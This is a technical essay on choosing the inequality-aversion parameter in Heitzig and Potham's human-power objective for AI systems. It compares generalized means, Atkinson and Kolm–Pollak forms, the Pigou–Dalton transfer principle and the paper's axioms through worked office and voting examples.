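# Choosing an inequality-aversion parameter for distributions of human power

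## How power is measured and combined into one number

An inequality-aversion parameter is a number that sets how much a gain for someone who already has a lot counts against a loss for someone who has little. Economists have used such parameters since about 1970 to compare distributions of income. The same trade-off arises for an AI system meant to protect or increase people's power, because most of its possible actions will help some people more than others. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an objective for such a system, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rebuilt it on a set of axioms. Both versions contain an inequality-aversion parameter, written ξ (xi). In both, a person's power means how wide a range of possible goals they could reliably attain, given what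 they and everyone else are likely to do, rather than their command over other people.

Suppose an office has a manager who could attain any one of 16 goals, an analyst who could attain any one of 4, and a trainee who could attain any one of 2. An AI assistant has time for one of two projects. The first would raise the manager's attainable goals from 16 to 64. The second would raise the analyst's from 4 to 6 and the trainee's from 2 to 3. The first project adds 48 attainable goals and the second adds 3, but someone who cares mainly about the trainee will pick the second.

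Such conflicts can arise without ill will. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, bystanders lost power in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

### From single goals to one person's power

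Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as the set of world states in which the person would have what they wanted. The AI system estimates how well the person would do if they pursued each goal on a list of possible goals. It does not try to learn which goal anyone actually has.

That estimate is the person's capability C for the goal, a discounted probability between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states and 0 if it has reached an end state outside the goal. In every other state, C equals a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the expected value of C one step later. The expected value depends on a model of how the person would pursue the goal, which can allow for habits, social norms and mistakes. It also depends on the AI system's behaviour and on what other people do, averaged over the goals they might have. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person will certainly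 reach in ten steps has C = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If they have an even chance of reaching it at that point, C is about 0.45.

The next step adds up capabilities over all the goals on the list, after raising each to a power ζ (zeta) greater than 1:

X = Σ C^ζ

X is the effective number of goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has X = k, and each uncertain or distant goal counts for less than one. The exponent ζ rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. With ζ = 1, both have X = 2. With ζ = 2, the first still has X = 2, but the second has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, the same as a person with no choice and one certain outcome.

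Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. If a person controls which of k outcomes occurs, the person has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone decides, with equal odds, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Setting ζ = 2 makes the second value −log₂ k, the negative of the first. This choice is more a convention than a finding about power. Elsewhere, they also require every state of the world to fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps a person's power from falling below 0 bits, but the symmetry argument sets that requirement aside.

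The word "effective" matters when people make errors. Suppose someone has k options, each leading to a different goal, and chooses the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures their accuracy. X then peaks at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) and declines as more options are added. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, X peaks at about 5.3 with about 19 options and falls to 2.8 with 100.

X also depends on the list of goals. Splitting each of one person's attainable goals into two finer ones, both attainable with certainty, doubles that person's X although nothing in their life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem in an appendix and suggest deriving the goals mechanically from the states of the world model, but X then depends on how those states are chosen.

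The last step takes a logarithm:

I = log₂ X

I measures the same power in bits. Each extra bit doubles the effective number of goals, so the manager, the analyst and the trainee have 4 bits, 2 bits and 1 bit. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add power across separate areas of life. Someone who can choose among 4 jobs and, independently, among 8 homes has 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Both scales rank any two people in the same order, but sums or averages across people can rank groups differently depending on the scale.

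### Means that lean toward the weak

The generalized mean of exponent p is a family of averages. Raise each value to the power p, average the results, and take the p-th root:

M_p = [(1/n) Σ X^p]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the smallest value in the group. Lowering p pulls the average toward the weakest person's value. For the office, the ordinary mean is 22/3, or about 7.3 options. The geometric mean is the cube root of 128 (16 × 4 × 2), or about 5.0. The harmonic mean is 3/(1/16 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 3/0.8125, or about 3.7.

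Each of these scores is an *equally distributed equivalent*, the level that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. At p = −1, an office in which all three people had 3.7 options would be as good as the real one, although its total would be only half as large. The idea comes from the British economist Tony Atkinson's 1970 paper on income inequality, though Aaberge et al. (2017) add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) explains that Atkinson measured inequality as the proportional gap between the ordinary mean and the equally distributed equivalent. He calculated this equivalent as a power mean of order p = 1 − ε, where ε is the degree of inequality aversion of an imagined independent judge. A higher ε means more concern for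 those with the least.

A small gain for a person with X options has a weight proportional to X^(−ε). If a manager has eight times as many options as a trainee, the same extra fraction of an option counts 8^ε times as much for the trainee as for the manager. This factor is 1 at ε = 0, 8 at ε = 1, 64 at ε = 2 and 512 at ε = 3.

| p | ε | ξ | Kind of average | Office score in options | Same score in bits |
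|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | ordinary mean | 7.3 | 2.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | geometric mean | 5.0 | 2.33 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | harmonic mean | 3.7 | 1.88 |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | | 3.1 | 1.62 |
| −∞ | ∞ | ∞ | minimum | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row is *maximin*, which ranks distributions by the worst-off person alone. It ranks the current office equally with one that has 16, 8 and 2 options, since the trainee has 2 in both. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, then the next, so it ranks the second office higher, as does every finite ε. For any given pair of distributions, a large enough ε gives the same ranking as leximin, even though the score tends to the minimum. The score can approach this minimum slowly. At p = −10, the current office still scores 2.2, not 2.

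The same family is also used outside income studies. *Optimal Voting* (2026) evaluates voting rules with it and uses the standard names: utilitarian welfare at p = 1, Nash welfare at p = 0, and egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare at p = minus infinity. The exponent can also exceed 1. At p = plus infinity only the most powerful person counts, and the office would score 16. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) treats exponents below 1 as the proper range for welfare, with p = 1 and the minimum (p = minus infinity) as acceptable limits, because maximizing the mean then rewards a more equal distribution.

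### Heitzig and Potham's formula

The 2026 paper combines the power of everyone alive to the decision at a single moment as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ > 0.

Further parameters then govern how the AI system weighs present against later power and how it treats uncertainty, but ξ alone settles the division among people at one moment. Since I = log₂ X, the term 2^(−ξI) is simply X^(−ξ). P is therefore high when the sum of X^(−ξ) is low, and that happens exactly when the generalized mean of X with exponent −ξ is high. For a fixed group of n people the two are related by

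P = ξ · log₂ M_(−ξ) − log₂ n,

so they always rank distributions in the same order. This gives the conversion in the table: p = −ξ and ε = 1 + ξ. When Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 in 2025, they were using what an economist looking at the count of options would call an inequality aversion of 2.

P is good for ranking distributions, but its values are hard to interpret. For the office at ξ = 1, P is −log₂ 0.8125, or about 0.3 bits, although even the trainee has 1 bit. The figure is low because the formula sums over people instead of averaging. The equally distributed equivalent, which uses the average, is 1.88 bits and is a more natural summary. The sum also makes P depend on the number of people. Adding a fourth colleague with 16 options raises the harmonic mean from 3.7 to 4.6 but lowers P from 0.30 to 0.19. Only a newcomer with unlimited power would leave P unchanged. This discrepancy does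 not arise in Heitzig and Potham's model because its set of people is fixed. A designer who applied the formula to a population with births and deaths would have to decide which behaviour was right, and the choice of ξ would not settle that.

On the bit scale, economists know this way of averaging as the *Kolm–Pollak* form. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, use it to place supermarkets and polling stations, and write its equally distributed equivalent for quantities z as

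−(1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(−κz)].

If z is bits of power and κ = ξ ln 2 (about 0.69 ξ), the result is the logarithm of the generalized mean above. For a good thing such as power, this result approaches the ordinary mean of the bits as κ goes to zero, and the worst-off person's bits as κ grows.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, distinguish the Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak forms by two invariances. If everyone's amount doubles, the Atkinson equivalent doubles, and if everyone's amount rises by the same number of units, the Kolm–Pollak equivalent rises by that number. The two forms express rival views of inequality when applied to incomes, but for power they express the same view on different scales, because doubling everyone's options gives everyone one more bit. Fleurbaey and Zambrano use the same change of variable in a proof, where a Kolm–Pollak parameter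 α on the logarithm becomes an Atkinson parameter of 1 + α on the original quantity. Heitzig and Potham give the equivalence as their reason for choosing this form. It also means that a delay which shrinks all capabilities by the same factor takes the same number of bits from everyone and leaves the ranking of distributions unchanged, which is one of the axioms behind the 2026 formula.

Published values of inequality aversion are therefore not directly comparable. Horton and colleagues use the letter ε, as Atkinson does, but theirs is a version of κ rescaled by the size of the quantities in the data. For the office's 4, 2 and 1 bits, their ε = 1 corresponds to ξ ≈ 0.48, while Atkinson's ε = 1, applied to the number of options, corresponds to ξ = 0. Applying Atkinson's formula directly to the bits would give yet another measure, and it breaks down for a person with no choice, whose power is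 0 bits.

### Two meanings of "the sum"

A designer who wants no special treatment for anyone might tell an AI system to maximize the sum of human power, which could be counted in options or in bits. Doubling the manager's options from 16 to 32 raises the office's total from 22 options to 38, while doubling the trainee's from 2 to 4 raises it only to 24. In bits, either change raises the total from 7 to 8, so the two count equally.

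Adding up options corresponds to p = 1. Adding up bits ranks distributions as p = 0 does, since the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. If the trainee loses their only bit, leaving them with a single option and so no choice, and the manager gains one bit, the total in bits stays at 7 but the total in options rises from 22 to 37. Someone who thinks in bits will therefore see the sum of options as strongly favoring concentrated power, while someone who thinks in options will see the sum of bits as already fairly egalitarian. Before the change, the sum of bits counts a small gain in options for the trainee eight times as much as the same gain for the manager.

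The 1 appears in ε = 1 + ξ because ε is zero for the sum of options, while ξ is zero for the sum of bits. At exactly ξ = 0, the formula for P gives every distribution the same score, so the sum of bits is the limit of the ranking as ξ shrinks to zero, not a member of the family. Heitzig and Potham require ξ to be positive, which rules out both sums.

The same ambiguity affects an older measure, "empowerment", which is the amount of information, also in bits, that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. Heitzig and Potham prove that their own I is never lower than empowerment in a simple one-step setting with a fully rational person and ζ = 1. A programmer who adds up empowerment across users has in effect chosen ε = 1 on the scale of options, whether or not they meant to take a view on equality.

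### Why a value has to be chosen

Some comparisons do not depend on the parameter. If one action leaves everyone with more power than another does, it ranks higher at every value. Creedy reports a more general result by Atkinson for income. It uses Lorenz curves, which show the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If the curves of two distributions do not cross, Atkinson's measure ranks them in the same order for every ε. But in practice the curves cross more often than not, and Atkinson found that the ranking of a number of countries changed substantially as ε rose.

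Any two values of p rank some pair of distributions differently. For example, compare the office with one in which all three people have exactly 4 options, which scores 4 at every p. The original office scores 5.0 at p = 0, so it ranks higher, but only 3.7 at p = −1, so it ranks lower. The same construction works for any two exponents, however close, because the office's score differs between them. An equal distribution whose score lies between those two scores will rank above the office at the lower exponent and below it at the higher one.

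An AI system that acts on an aggregate of human power has to rank its possible actions, so it will have one of these values built in even if nobody specified it. In the choice between the assistant's two projects, helping the manager scores higher by 70 options to 25 if the system adds up options, and by 9 bits to about 8.2 if it adds up bits. The order reverses at ξ ≈ 0.24, and at ξ = 1 helping the analyst and the trainee scores 5.3, compared with 3.9 for helping the manager.

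## The transfer principle applied to power

Economists usually narrow the range of acceptable exponents with the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, under which moving some amount from a person with more to a person with less is an improvement as long as the two do not swap ranks. Every exponent below 1 satisfies this principle for income, so it excludes little there. It can exclude much more for power, depending on whether the amount moved is measured in options or bits.

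### Origins and formal statement

The transfer principle goes back to *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) by the British economist Arthur Pigou. His later book *The Economics of Welfare* argued that moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, turned this into a test for measures of inequality. He assumed that welfare adds up across people, that the same income gives everyone the same welfare, and that each extra pound adds less than the one before. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one then reduces inequality if it is smaller than the gap between their incomes, and a transfer of half the gap reduces it most. Dalton rejected the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean) by this test, because it stays the same when people just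 above the mean pay for "additional comforts for millionaires".

Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, point out that these early texts allow several versions of the principle, and that the version economists settled on may not fit how people perceive inequality. That version, for any quantity z, says the following. Suppose z_i > z_j, and an amount δ > 0 moves from i to j so that

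z_i − δ ≥ z_j + δ.

If nobody else's amount changes, the new distribution is strictly better.

Many rankings add up the same function f of each person's amount. The transfer then changes the total by

[f(z_j + δ) − f(z_j)] − [f(z_i) − f(z_i − δ)],

which is the recipient's gain minus the giver's loss. For a continuous f, this is positive for every permitted transfer exactly when f is strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, describe how Atkinson's 1970 theorem about income covered such sums, and how Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, extended it to rankings that are not sums. The general condition is S-concavity:

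W(Bz) ≥ W(z).

Here W is the score and B is any table of non-negative weights in which each row and each column sums to 1. Multiplying by B replaces each person's amount with a weighted average of the original amounts, and a transfer is the simplest case.

Maximin satisfies this weak inequality but not the strict principle, because it ignores transfers among people above the bottom. Leximin satisfies both.

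### Options or bits

If one person has 8 options (3 bits) and another has 2 (1 bit), moving 3 options from the first to the second leaves each with 5. Moving 1 bit instead leaves each with 2 bits, which is 4 options. Both transfers equalize the two people's power, but moving the bit takes 4 options from the first person and gives the second only 2, so the total falls from 10 to 8.

The original pair scores 5 at p = 1, 4.5 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0 and 3.2 at p = −1. Two people with 4 options each score 4 at every exponent. Moving the bit therefore lowers the score if we add up options (p = 1), leaves it unchanged if we add up bits (p = 0), and raises it only if p is negative.

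The general rule follows from the concavity condition. On the count X, the generalized mean ranks distributions by the sum of X^p / p (or of log X at p = 0), and this function is strictly concave whenever p < 1. Substituting X = 2^I gives 2^(pI) / p, whose second derivative with respect to I is

p (ln 2)² 2^(pI).

This is negative only when p < 0. The transfer principle therefore requires ε > 0 if power is measured in options and ε > 1 if it is measured in bits.

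The gap between the two readings widens with inequality. If one person has 1,024 options and another has 2, moving one bit leaves them with 512 and 4, so the first loses 512 options and the second gains 2. For small changes, the principle on options requires only that an extra option count more for the person with fewer. The principle on bits requires that, if the manager has eight times as many options as the trainee, an extra option count more than eight times as much for the trainee. *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth* (2001) examines two comparable principles for other goods, both based on proportional transfers, and describes them as more egalitarian than Pigou–Dalton.

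What the transfer principle implies depends on the unit, as income shows. If statisticians recorded incomes as logarithms, then under the same wording it would be an improvement to cut one income from 80,000 to 40,000 to raise another from 20,000 to 40,000, although the two people together would lose 20,000. Atkinson's measure with ε = 0.5, which satisfies the ordinary transfer principle, ranks the result below the original distribution.

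The limit on p depends on the unit of power. If power were the square root of the number of options, the principle would require p < 0.5. On the scale −1/X, it would require p < −1, and ξ = 1 would no longer satisfy it. In each case the principle requires more inequality aversion than the unit already contains, so it cannot by itself determine how much is enough.

Heitzig and Potham state the principle in bits. In 2026 they justified the logarithm by arguing that power should add up across independent parts of one person's life, which has nothing to do with fairness between people. In 2025 they had called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because the later step of combining people applies a further transformation. That is right as long as the later step can undo the earlier one, but once the transfer principle restricts the later step, the choice of unit affects the result.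 If they had applied the principle to the number of options instead, every ξ above −1 would have satisfied it, including the sum of bits, which their 2026 proof rules out by applying the principle to bits.

Dalton considered a formula in which welfare is the logarithm of income, but rejected it because he thought that at high incomes it takes more than a proportionate rise to produce the same gain in welfare. This makes welfare concave in the logarithm of income, the same condition that the transfer principle imposes on bits. His preferred formula, w = c − 1/x, leads to the harmonic mean, which is also what ξ = 1 gives for power. But Dalton was making a claim about how income affects people's welfare, and one could dispute it with evidence. The corresponding claim for power is that going from 2 options to 4 matters more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. Many people would probably accept that,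 but it needs its own defence and does not follow from measuring power in bits.

### Whether power can move from one person to another

Dalton limited his principle to cases in which total income and the number of people stay constant. A payment keeps total income constant because the money that leaves one account arrives in another, but power often has no such constant total.

Suppose the manager, the analyst and the trainee have to decide on a single proposal. The only possible goals are that it passes and that it fails, and each person expects the others to want either outcome with equal probability. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the following effective numbers of goals:

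| Decision rule | Manager | Analyst | Trainee | Total in options | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| Everyone has a veto | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 3.19 | 0.26 |
| Only manager and analyst have a veto | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 3.13 | −0.03 |
| Majority vote | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 0.51 |

Under majority voting, for example, each person gets their way unless both of the others disagree, which has a probability of 1/4. The capability for either goal is 3/4, and X = 2 × (3/4)² = 1.125. (Some values are below 1 because the example leaves out the requirement that the present state already fulfils a goal.)

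When the trainee loses their veto, they lose about 0.44 effective options and their two colleagues gain about 0.38 between them. When the manager gives up sole control in favor of a majority vote, the manager loses 0.875 and the others gain 1.25. Neither change is a transfer in Dalton's sense, on either scale.

Whether the total rises or falls can also depend on which other choices are counted. Suppose the three also have 16, 4 and 2 other options, independent of this decision. Effective numbers then multiply, so they have 32, 2 and 1 when the manager decides alone, and 18, 4.5 and 2.25 under majority voting. The total in options now falls from 35 to about 25, although the same reform raised it when only the proposal was counted. The total in bits rises by about 1.5 in both cases. This is an advantage of bits, because the assessment of a reform should not depend on unrelated choices, but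 it does not show that a bit is worth the same to the manager and the trainee.

When two distributions have different totals, economists can compare them using the *generalized Lorenz* criterion, which Foster and colleagues attribute to Anthony Shorrocks (1983). It compares running totals of absolute amounts, starting with the worst-off person, then the two worst-off, and so on. If one distribution's running totals are never lower and sometimes higher, it comes first in every increasing ranking that satisfies the strict transfer principle. Measured in bits, the running totals rise from 0, 1 and 6 to about 1.2, 3.3 and 7.5 under majority voting, so the reform ranks higher for every negative p. Measured in options, they go from 1, 3 and 35 to 2.25, 6.75 and 24.75. Because the first two totals rise and the last falls, the criterion can't rank the two distributions, and their order depends on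 p, switching at p ≈ 0.43.

Some changes in power take nothing from anyone. A manager who shares an archive password with a trainee can still read the archive, so the trainee gains power and nobody loses any. But if the password controls something only one person can use at a time, sharing it makes the manager's own plans less reliable. An AI system can also create power by accepting more human control. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a working pause button gives the person one extra bit of power while the system is running, without taking it from any other human. The transfer principle applies to such gains only when the system has to choose who receives them.

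### Transferring resources

Money, computing time and access to meeting rooms are easier to move than power, but equal resources do not guarantee equal power. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides a fixed amount between two people, where m units give a person f(m) bits. It will prefer an equal split if f is linear, concave or only mildly convex. The exact condition is that 2^(−ξf(m)) remains convex, which for a smooth f means

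f″ < ξ ln 2 · (f′)².

A larger ξ therefore makes equal splits rank higher in more cases, but large fixed costs are an exception. If a workshop costs 10 units and gives its owner 3 more bits of power, splitting 10 units equally between two people leaves both without a workshop. Giving all 10 units to one person raises that person's power without lowering anyone else's, so the unequal split ranks higher for every finite p.

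This also gives the choice between bits and options practical meaning. Heitzig and Potham suggest that f might be linear if people can pay others to make independent choices in their favor. Transferring money would then transfer bits and keep their total constant. If options instead increased in proportion to money, transferring money would keep the total number of options constant. Both relationships seem plausible for some purchases, but probably neither holds in general.

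Transfers of resources can also hurt the people who receive them. Foster and colleagues construct a market with two goods and three people, in which the richest person gives a little of both goods to one poorer person and much more to the other. The second recipient's extra demand changes the relative price from 1 to 7/6. The first recipient's share of income rises, but their utility falls from 600 to about 593. Unlike a rule that only equalized resources, a power measure based on what people can attain would include such effects if the system's world model predicted them.

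### People who value options differently

Pigou limited the transfer principle to people "of similar temperament", and removing that limit creates a serious difficulty. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) study the principle for people who have several goods and different preferences among them. Their version covers only transfers from someone who has at least as much of every good as the recipient and more of some, and the transfer must leave that order in place. They combine it with the weak Pareto principle, under which one distribution is better than another if everyone prefers it. A consistent ranking of distributions can satisfy both principles if everyone has the same preferences, but not if any two people's preferences differ, even if the ranking leaves many pairs of distributions unranked.

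For example, Maya and Tom each have access to some jobs and some homes. Maya cares three times as much about an extra job as about an extra home, and Tom has the opposite priorities.

| Situation | Maya: jobs, homes | Tom: jobs, homes | Maya's valuation | Tom's valuation | Combinations: Maya, Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1 | 12, 8 | 28 | 36 | 9, 96 |
| B | 10, 4 | 11, 5 | 34 | 26 | 40, 55 |
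| C | 8, 12 | 1, 9 | 36 | 28 | 96, 9 |
| D | 5, 11 | 4, 10 | 26 | 34 | 55, 40 |

Tom has more of both goods in A, and moving one job and three homes to Maya produces B, so B is at least as good as A. Both people prefer C to B. Maya has more of both goods in C, and moving three jobs and one home to Tom produces D, so D is at least as good as C. But both people prefer A to D, so the ranking is circular.

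Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that giving one principle priority and using the other only to settle the remaining cases still produces circular rankings. An exception applies when two people divide fixed total resources (the totals in the example vary), but not when three people do. A designer who told an AI system to equalize money, access rights and computing time as separate goods and to respect unanimous preferences would therefore be giving it contradictory instructions.

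Heitzig and Potham avoid the contradiction because they reduce each person's options to one number before comparing people. If every combination of a job and a home is a possible goal, Maya and Tom have 9 and 96 options in A, and 40 and 55 in B. C reverses A's numbers, and D reverses B's. Every ξ above 0 ranks B and D equally, and above A and C. This ranking isn't circular, but the system would choose B over C although both people prefer C, and D over A although both prefer A. The ranking favors any change that gives everyone more power, but people can all prefer a change that gives one of them less.

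Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out actual preferences because, they argue, people's goals change, behavior does not reveal them uniquely, and predictions of them are always uncertain. Fleurbaey and Trannoy's position allows for this argument, because they advise against comparing bundles without regard to preferences only when information about preferences is available and using it is ethically acceptable. They give postgraduate education as an example of missing information, since many countries have no market for it, and the black-market price at which poor people sell kidneys as an example of information that one might refuse to use.

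The reply is stronger for the distant future than for a choice people face now. An assistant could ask Maya and Tom whether they prefer B or C. If both said C, the assistant's uncertainty about their goals would be a weak reason to choose B.

Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course in which the system learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. Suppose each goal is a single job or a single home, and the system weights them three to one according to each person's priorities. Each person's power is then proportional to their valuation in the table. The two people's values are 28 and 36 in both A and C, and 26 and 34 in both B and D, so every exponent ranks A and C higher, the reverse of the earlier order. The move from A to B is also no longer a transfer, because it takes 10 from Tom, gives 6 to Maya and reverses their ranks.

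This solution depends on treating a unit of Maya's valuation as equal to a unit of Tom's, which their preferences alone cannot establish. *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* makes the more general point that, with several goods, we need a concept of individual well-being before we can say which transfers go from better-off to worse-off people. Weighting by predicted goals also loses some of the protection of a goal-agnostic measure. In A, Maya has only one home available, and a system that predicts she will keep caring mainly about jobs will give that restriction little weight.

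## What axioms settle and what they leave open

In 2026 Heitzig and Potham set out nine axioms, including the transfer principle in bits, for combining individual power into the score P. They prove that the axioms lead to P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) with ξ above 0. The proof shows which axiom produces the inequality aversion, and that axiom need not be the transfer principle.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
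| P0 Individualism | The score depends only on how much power each person has. |
| P1 Anonymity | Swapping two people's amounts of power leaves the score unchanged. |
| P2 Continuity and strict increase | Tiny changes in power never make the score jump, and it rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses. |
| P3 Independence | If someone has the same power in two situations, the level of that power does not affect which situation ranks higher. |
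| P4 Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. |
| P5 Delay invariance | Shrinking everyone's capabilities by one common factor does not change the ranking. |
| P6 Inequality aversion | Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, raises the score. |
| P7 Limited trade-off | A person can suffer some loss that no gain for an equally powerful person makes up for. |
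| P8 Composition additivity | If there is only one person, and their life splits into independent parts, the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. |

P2 excludes maximin, which ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off person. It also excludes leximin, which is discontinuous because even the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people with more power. P2 counts a gain for the most powerful person as an improvement whenever nobody else loses, which some egalitarians reject.

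### From the axioms to the formula

By P3, the rate at which the system trades the analyst's power against the trainee's cannot depend on how much power the manager has. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that a continuous, strictly increasing ranking with this property, for three or more people, must come from a sum. With anonymity, the score therefore has the form

P = F(Σ f(I)),

where f converts one person's bits into a contribution and F rescales the total. P4 ensures that f and F are the same for groups of every size.

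Delay invariance then restricts f, because a common delay takes the same number of bits from everyone. For a smooth f, the exchange rate between two people with x and y bits is f′(x)/f′(y), and it has to stay the same when both lose δ bits. So f′(x − δ)/f′(x) must be the same at every x. Only exponentials have this property, which gives f′(x) = c · 2^(−ξx) for some positive c and a ξ of any sign. Integrating leaves three forms, apart from constants:

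- for ξ < 0, f = 2^(−ξI), which is a positive power of X;
- for ξ = 0, f = I, the plain sum of bits;
- for ξ > 0, f = −2^(−ξI), which is −X^(−ξ).

The three forms are the generalized means with p above, at and below 0. Heitzig and Potham choose among them with either P6, which requires f to be strictly concave in bits, or P7, which requires f to have an upper bound. Either condition leaves only the form with p below 0.

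P8 determines F. A lone person's bits add up across independent parts of life, so the values of 2^(−ξI) multiply, and only a logarithm turns that product back into a sum. P8 cannot extend to several people. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has none in one part of life, and the reverse holds in another. At ξ = 1 each part scores about −0.58, but the whole, where each person has 1 bit, scores 0 rather than the sum of the two parts' scores.

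The outer logarithm does not affect how P ranks distributions at one moment, but it does affect a later step in the calculation. Heitzig and Potham multiply P by a second parameter, η, which sets how strongly the system avoids fluctuations in power over time. For one person, P equals ξI, so raising ξ from 1 to 3 without changing η triples the weight ηξ on that person's bits, even though inequality cannot arise with only one person.

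### Inequality aversion without the transfer principle

P4 makes P6 and P7 unnecessary. Suppose f had one of the two forms without an upper bound. If a person joined an office and their power grew without limit, the sum would tend to infinity whatever power the others had. The score would then approach the same limit for all offices of the same size, whether their people were powerful or had no choices. P4 requires that limit to equal the office's score before the person joined, so all offices of the same size would have the same score, which contradicts P2. Only the third form remains, and it satisfies P6 and P7. The published proof derives from P4 that f tends to zero as power grows, but uses this only to remove a leftover constant.

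P4 forces f to be concave at every level of power only in combination with delay invariance. For example, f = −1/(100 + X) has an upper bound and satisfies P0 to P4. If two people have 16 and 4 options, the total is about −0.0182. Moving one bit from the first person to the second leaves both with 8 options and lowers the total to about −0.0185, so the transfer makes things worse. With 1,600 and 400 options, the same transfer makes things better. Delay invariance rules out such a reversal, so the upper bound at high levels of power forces f to be concave at low levels too.

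The transfer principle therefore follows from the other axioms, so listing it adds no support for ξ above 0. This partly helps Heitzig and Potham, because the exponents the principle excludes depend on whether it is applied to options or bits. P4 doesn't depend on the unit in this way, because a person with unlimited options also has unlimited bits, and adding that person has the same effect in either unit.

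The egalitarian judgment is still present in P4, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge when they explain that they want the most powerful people to have zero weight in the limit. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) is similarly explicit about a different set of axioms, which leads to a Gini-type measure. Its moral premise is a dominance axiom, but the formula derived from the axioms looks much stronger than that premise.

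### A lower limit and no value

Every positive ξ satisfies all nine axioms, so they do not settle the choice between the assistant's two projects, whose ranking reverses at ξ ≈ 0.24. Heitzig and Potham say that they demand "rather strong inequality aversion", but the axioms alone do not guarantee it. Under the formula, a large enough gain to an equally powerful person can offset any loss smaller than 1/ξ bits. At ξ = 0.01, that includes any loss under 100 bits, so P7 holds but protects almost nobody.

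In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham assumed the transfer principle outright, which left any strictly concave f available. They chose the exponential because economists commonly use it and because it matches the Atkinson form on the scale of options. Their design choices required ξ to be at least 1, and they set it to 1 so that no gain for one other person could justify taking away someone's last binary choice.

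The 2026 paper gives a better argument for the shape of the formula, based on delay invariance rather than common practice. It no longer requires ξ to be at least 1, and it turns the argument about a last choice into a corollary about what different values of ξ protect. Its conclusion about the parameter is therefore weaker, but it does not show that the earlier value was wrong.

### Independence and rank-based measures

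P3 narrows the choice considerably, because other egalitarian rankings fail it. The *Gini coefficient*, for example, measures inequality by the gaps between all pairs of people. The corresponding score for three people is (5 × lowest + 3 × middle + highest) / 9, which equals the average minus one ninth of the sum of the three gaps. Applied to bits, this score satisfies P0, P1, P2, P5, P6 and P8 but fails P3, P4 and P7.

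Suppose one action leaves Ana with 1 bit and Ben with 7, another leaves them with 3 each, and neither affects Carl. If Carl has 0 bits, the weighted totals before division are 10 for the unequal outcome and 12 for the equal one. If he has 10 bits, they are 36 and 34. Which action ranks higher therefore depends on Carl's power, even though neither action changes it. Under the sum that P3 requires, Carl contributes the same amount to both totals, so his power doesn't affect the ranking.

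This is a large practical advantage for an AI system, because it can compare two local actions without knowing how powerful everyone else in the world is. Heitzig and Potham (2025) mention another advantage, which is that a system can estimate a sum by sampling people. Economists have a related reason, *subgroup consistency*, which requires a measure to improve overall if it improves in one region and worsens in none. In *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, Foster and Shorrocks (1991) called this property simple and attractive, and observed that many poverty measures then recently proposed violated it.

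According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, Atkinson's measures and every generalized mean satisfy subgroup consistency, but the Gini coefficient violates it. The book also gives the average income of the poorest 20% as a violation, because a policy can raise that average in every region of a country and lower it nationally. Separate AI systems could each improve such a measure in their own district and together worsen it for the whole country.

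The Gini's verdict still has some merit. If Carl has 10 bits, Ben is closer to being a counterweight with 7 than with 3. This may matter, perhaps more for power than for income, because a very powerful person can restrict what others do. Heitzig and Potham's measure captures part of this indirectly. If Ben's strength restrains Carl, Ana can attain more goals, so her own power rises. But the measure counts this effect only if the system predicts it, and only insofar as it changes somebody's individual power.

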